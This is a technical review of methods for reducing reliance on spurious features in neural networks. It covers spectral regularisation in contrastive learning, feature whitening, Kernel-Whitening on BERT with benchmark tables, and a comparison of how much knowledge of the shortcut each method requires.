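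Researchers knew that supervised networks prefer simple features, but Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Views Can Be Deceiving* that it was unclear how much networks trained without labels encode spurious ones. Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the spectrum of the learned features in *Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization*. Early in training, the network relies on a few dominant directions. In a workshop paper, *Spectral Dynamics of Contrastive Learning with Spurious Features*, Ghanooni, Wagner and colleagues give theoretical and experimental evidence that spurious features tend to occupy these early directions. The features can then collapse into a few dimensions, leaving a later classifier little else to use.

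Their remedy is a training penalty that pushes the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix towards equality. A simple example would be the sum of the squared eigenvalues, with their total held fixed. Eigenvalues of 9 and 1 would then give a penalty of 82, while 5 and 5 would give 50. A network that had encoded little besides the colour of the water could lower the penalty by encoding something else about the photograph.

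Ghanooni and colleagues report consistent gains in robustness and in performance on new tasks for both SimCLR and SimSiam, a related method that only pulls matching copies together. But the penalty can't guarantee that the new directions describe the boat rather than the clouds.

Holstege and colleagues argue that whitening a trained network's features can achieve the same effect without retraining, but this works only if the network has learned the core feature at least weakly. One could measure how often this limit matters by fitting the same classifier to whitened features from an ordinary network and to features from a regularised one.

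### Is removing linear correlation enough?

Two variables can be uncorrelated even if one completely determines the other. Let the core value x be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the background value be b = x². Their covariance is the average of xb = x³ minus the product of the averages of x and b, which is 0 − 0 × 2/3 = 0. Joint whitening therefore only rescales the two values, and x still determines b.

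A linear classifier cannot reconstruct b from x, because the best straight line through the three points is flat. A layer with two nonlinear units can do so by computing max(0, x) in one unit and max(0, −x) in the other. Their sum is 1, 0 and 1 for the three values of x, which matches b. A network with such a layer after the whitening step could use the background even though it receives only the core value.

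Cho and colleagues acknowledge that zero correlation does not imply independence. They respond that the layer after the whitening step is linear, and that deep networks tend to learn features that let a linear layer separate the classes. Because the target encoder is frozen, earlier layers cannot adapt to reintroduce the attribute.

This reply works for the classifier's score, but the final decision is not linear. For an attribute with two values, zero covariance means only that the average score is the same in both groups. Suppose women's scores are 2 or −2 and men's are 0.5 or −0.5, each half the time. Both averages are 0, so score and gender are uncorrelated. But a model that answers "older" for scores above 1 gives that answer to half of the women and none of the men.

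*Group Robustness under the Microscope* (2025), a master's thesis, found that the features of minority groups systematically have larger top eigenvalues than those of other groups. Removing the correlation between features and attribute does not remove these differences in spread.

Some linear correlation can also remain. The bias classifier only has to put each image on the correct side of a boundary, so its score doesn't have to match the attribute exactly. If the best linear prediction of a from the bias half has a correlation of 0.95 with a, the target half's correlation with a can still be up to 0.31. The preferred setting of κ also leaves some correlation by design. In the example with t = g + a, the remainder's covariance with a at κ = 0.25 is 0.25 in the training data and −0.74 in balanced data. The good benchmark results therefore don't depend on removing linear correlation completely,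 and they can't show that complete removal would be sufficient.

#### Kernel-Whitening

In an earlier method, *Kernel-Whitening*, Gao, Dou and colleagues (2022) dealt with nonlinear dependence directly. They fine-tuned BERT on tasks such as MultiNLI, where pairs of sentences that share many words are often labelled "entailment", meaning that one follows from the other. They described each sentence by its similarity to a set of reference sentences, using a measure that falls off nonlinearly with distance, and whitened these similarities. Nonlinear relationships between the original features can become linear in this description. The researchers also reweighted the training examples to reduce the remaining dependence.

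The method uses no information about the shortcut. Gao and colleagues compared it with ordinary linear whitening, using 384 dimensions for both. The table shows accuracy on tests where the shortcut fails. HANS tests for reliance on the word-overlap shortcut, FEVER Symmetric tests fact-checking, and PAWS contains pairs of questions with similar words but different meanings.

| Test | BERT | Linear whitening | Kernel-Whitening |
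|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 61.1% | 70.4% | 70.9% |
| FEVER Symmetric, version 1 | 55.2% | 65.9% | 66.2% |
| FEVER Symmetric, version 2 | 63.1% | 68.3% | 70.3% |
| PAWS, different meanings | 9.8% | 41.3% | 43.2% |

Linear whitening provided most of the gain on every test. With 64 dimensions, it did better than the kernel version on two of the four tests. The results are averages of four runs with no reported spread, so the smaller differences could be chance. For these shortcuts, nonlinear dependence seems to matter much less than linear correlation. On PAWS, both methods scored over 20 points below BERT's 96.9% on pairs of questions with the same meaning.

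#### Which correlation to remove

*BiasFlow* (2026) compares three training penalties on CelebA, each combined with five training methods. One makes the class boundary perpendicular to the spurious direction. Its worst-group accuracy ranged from 38% to 78%, and *BiasFlow* attributes these weak results to spurious information that remains within each class. Another penalizes the share of the features' variance along the spurious direction. It scored lowest on the paper's own measure of bias, but its worst-group accuracy was between 0.6% and 47%, apparently because the penalty also removed information about the label.

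The most successful penalty acts on the average features of the groups within each class, and reached 61% to 83%. If it made the averages of two groups equal, the covariance between features and attribute would be zero within the class. This too is a linear condition, but unlike demographic parity, it lets the features differ between classes. The comparison used a single run, so it is only suggestive, but it agrees with the results for κ. How a method defines spurious correlation, including whether it accounts for the label, can matter more than whether it addresses nonlinear dependence.

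### What each method has to know

With attribute labels, a method can target spurious features specifically. For example, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses differences between the groups' average features to identify core and spurious directions, then discourages reliance on the spurious ones. The table compares this method with the other approaches.

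| Method | Required knowledge of the spurious feature | Role of the label g |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on background pixels | Its location in the image | Fitting the model |
| Controllable Feature Whitening | Its value for every training image | Training the target encoder and classifier |
| Penalty based on group averages | The group of every training image | Identifying directions and training |
| Kernel-Whitening | None | Fine-tuning the network |
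| Whitening of frozen features | None | Fitting the classifier |
| Spectral regularisation | None | None until someone fits a classifier |

A method that uses attribute labels can remove a shortcut whether its variance is large or small, but only if the relevant attribute was labeled. If older people in the photographs also wore glasses more often, whitening against gender would not remove that shortcut.

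Attribute labels help surprisingly little on the standard benchmarks. Controllable Feature Whitening beats NeuronTune, which uses no attribute labels, by only about one point of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and four on CelebA, though these figures come from separate experiments. The shortcuts in both datasets are well known and easy for a network to learn, which favours methods that look for dominant features or errors that reveal a shortcut. A faint shortcut, such as the single pixel in the Muon experiment, would be a harder test because flattening the spectrum could strengthen it.

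Spectral regularisation requires the least knowledge, but it acts before anyone has chosen a task, and so before any feature counts as spurious. A flatter spectrum can preserve information about both the bird and the background, but whoever fits the final classifier still has to make sure it uses the right kind.
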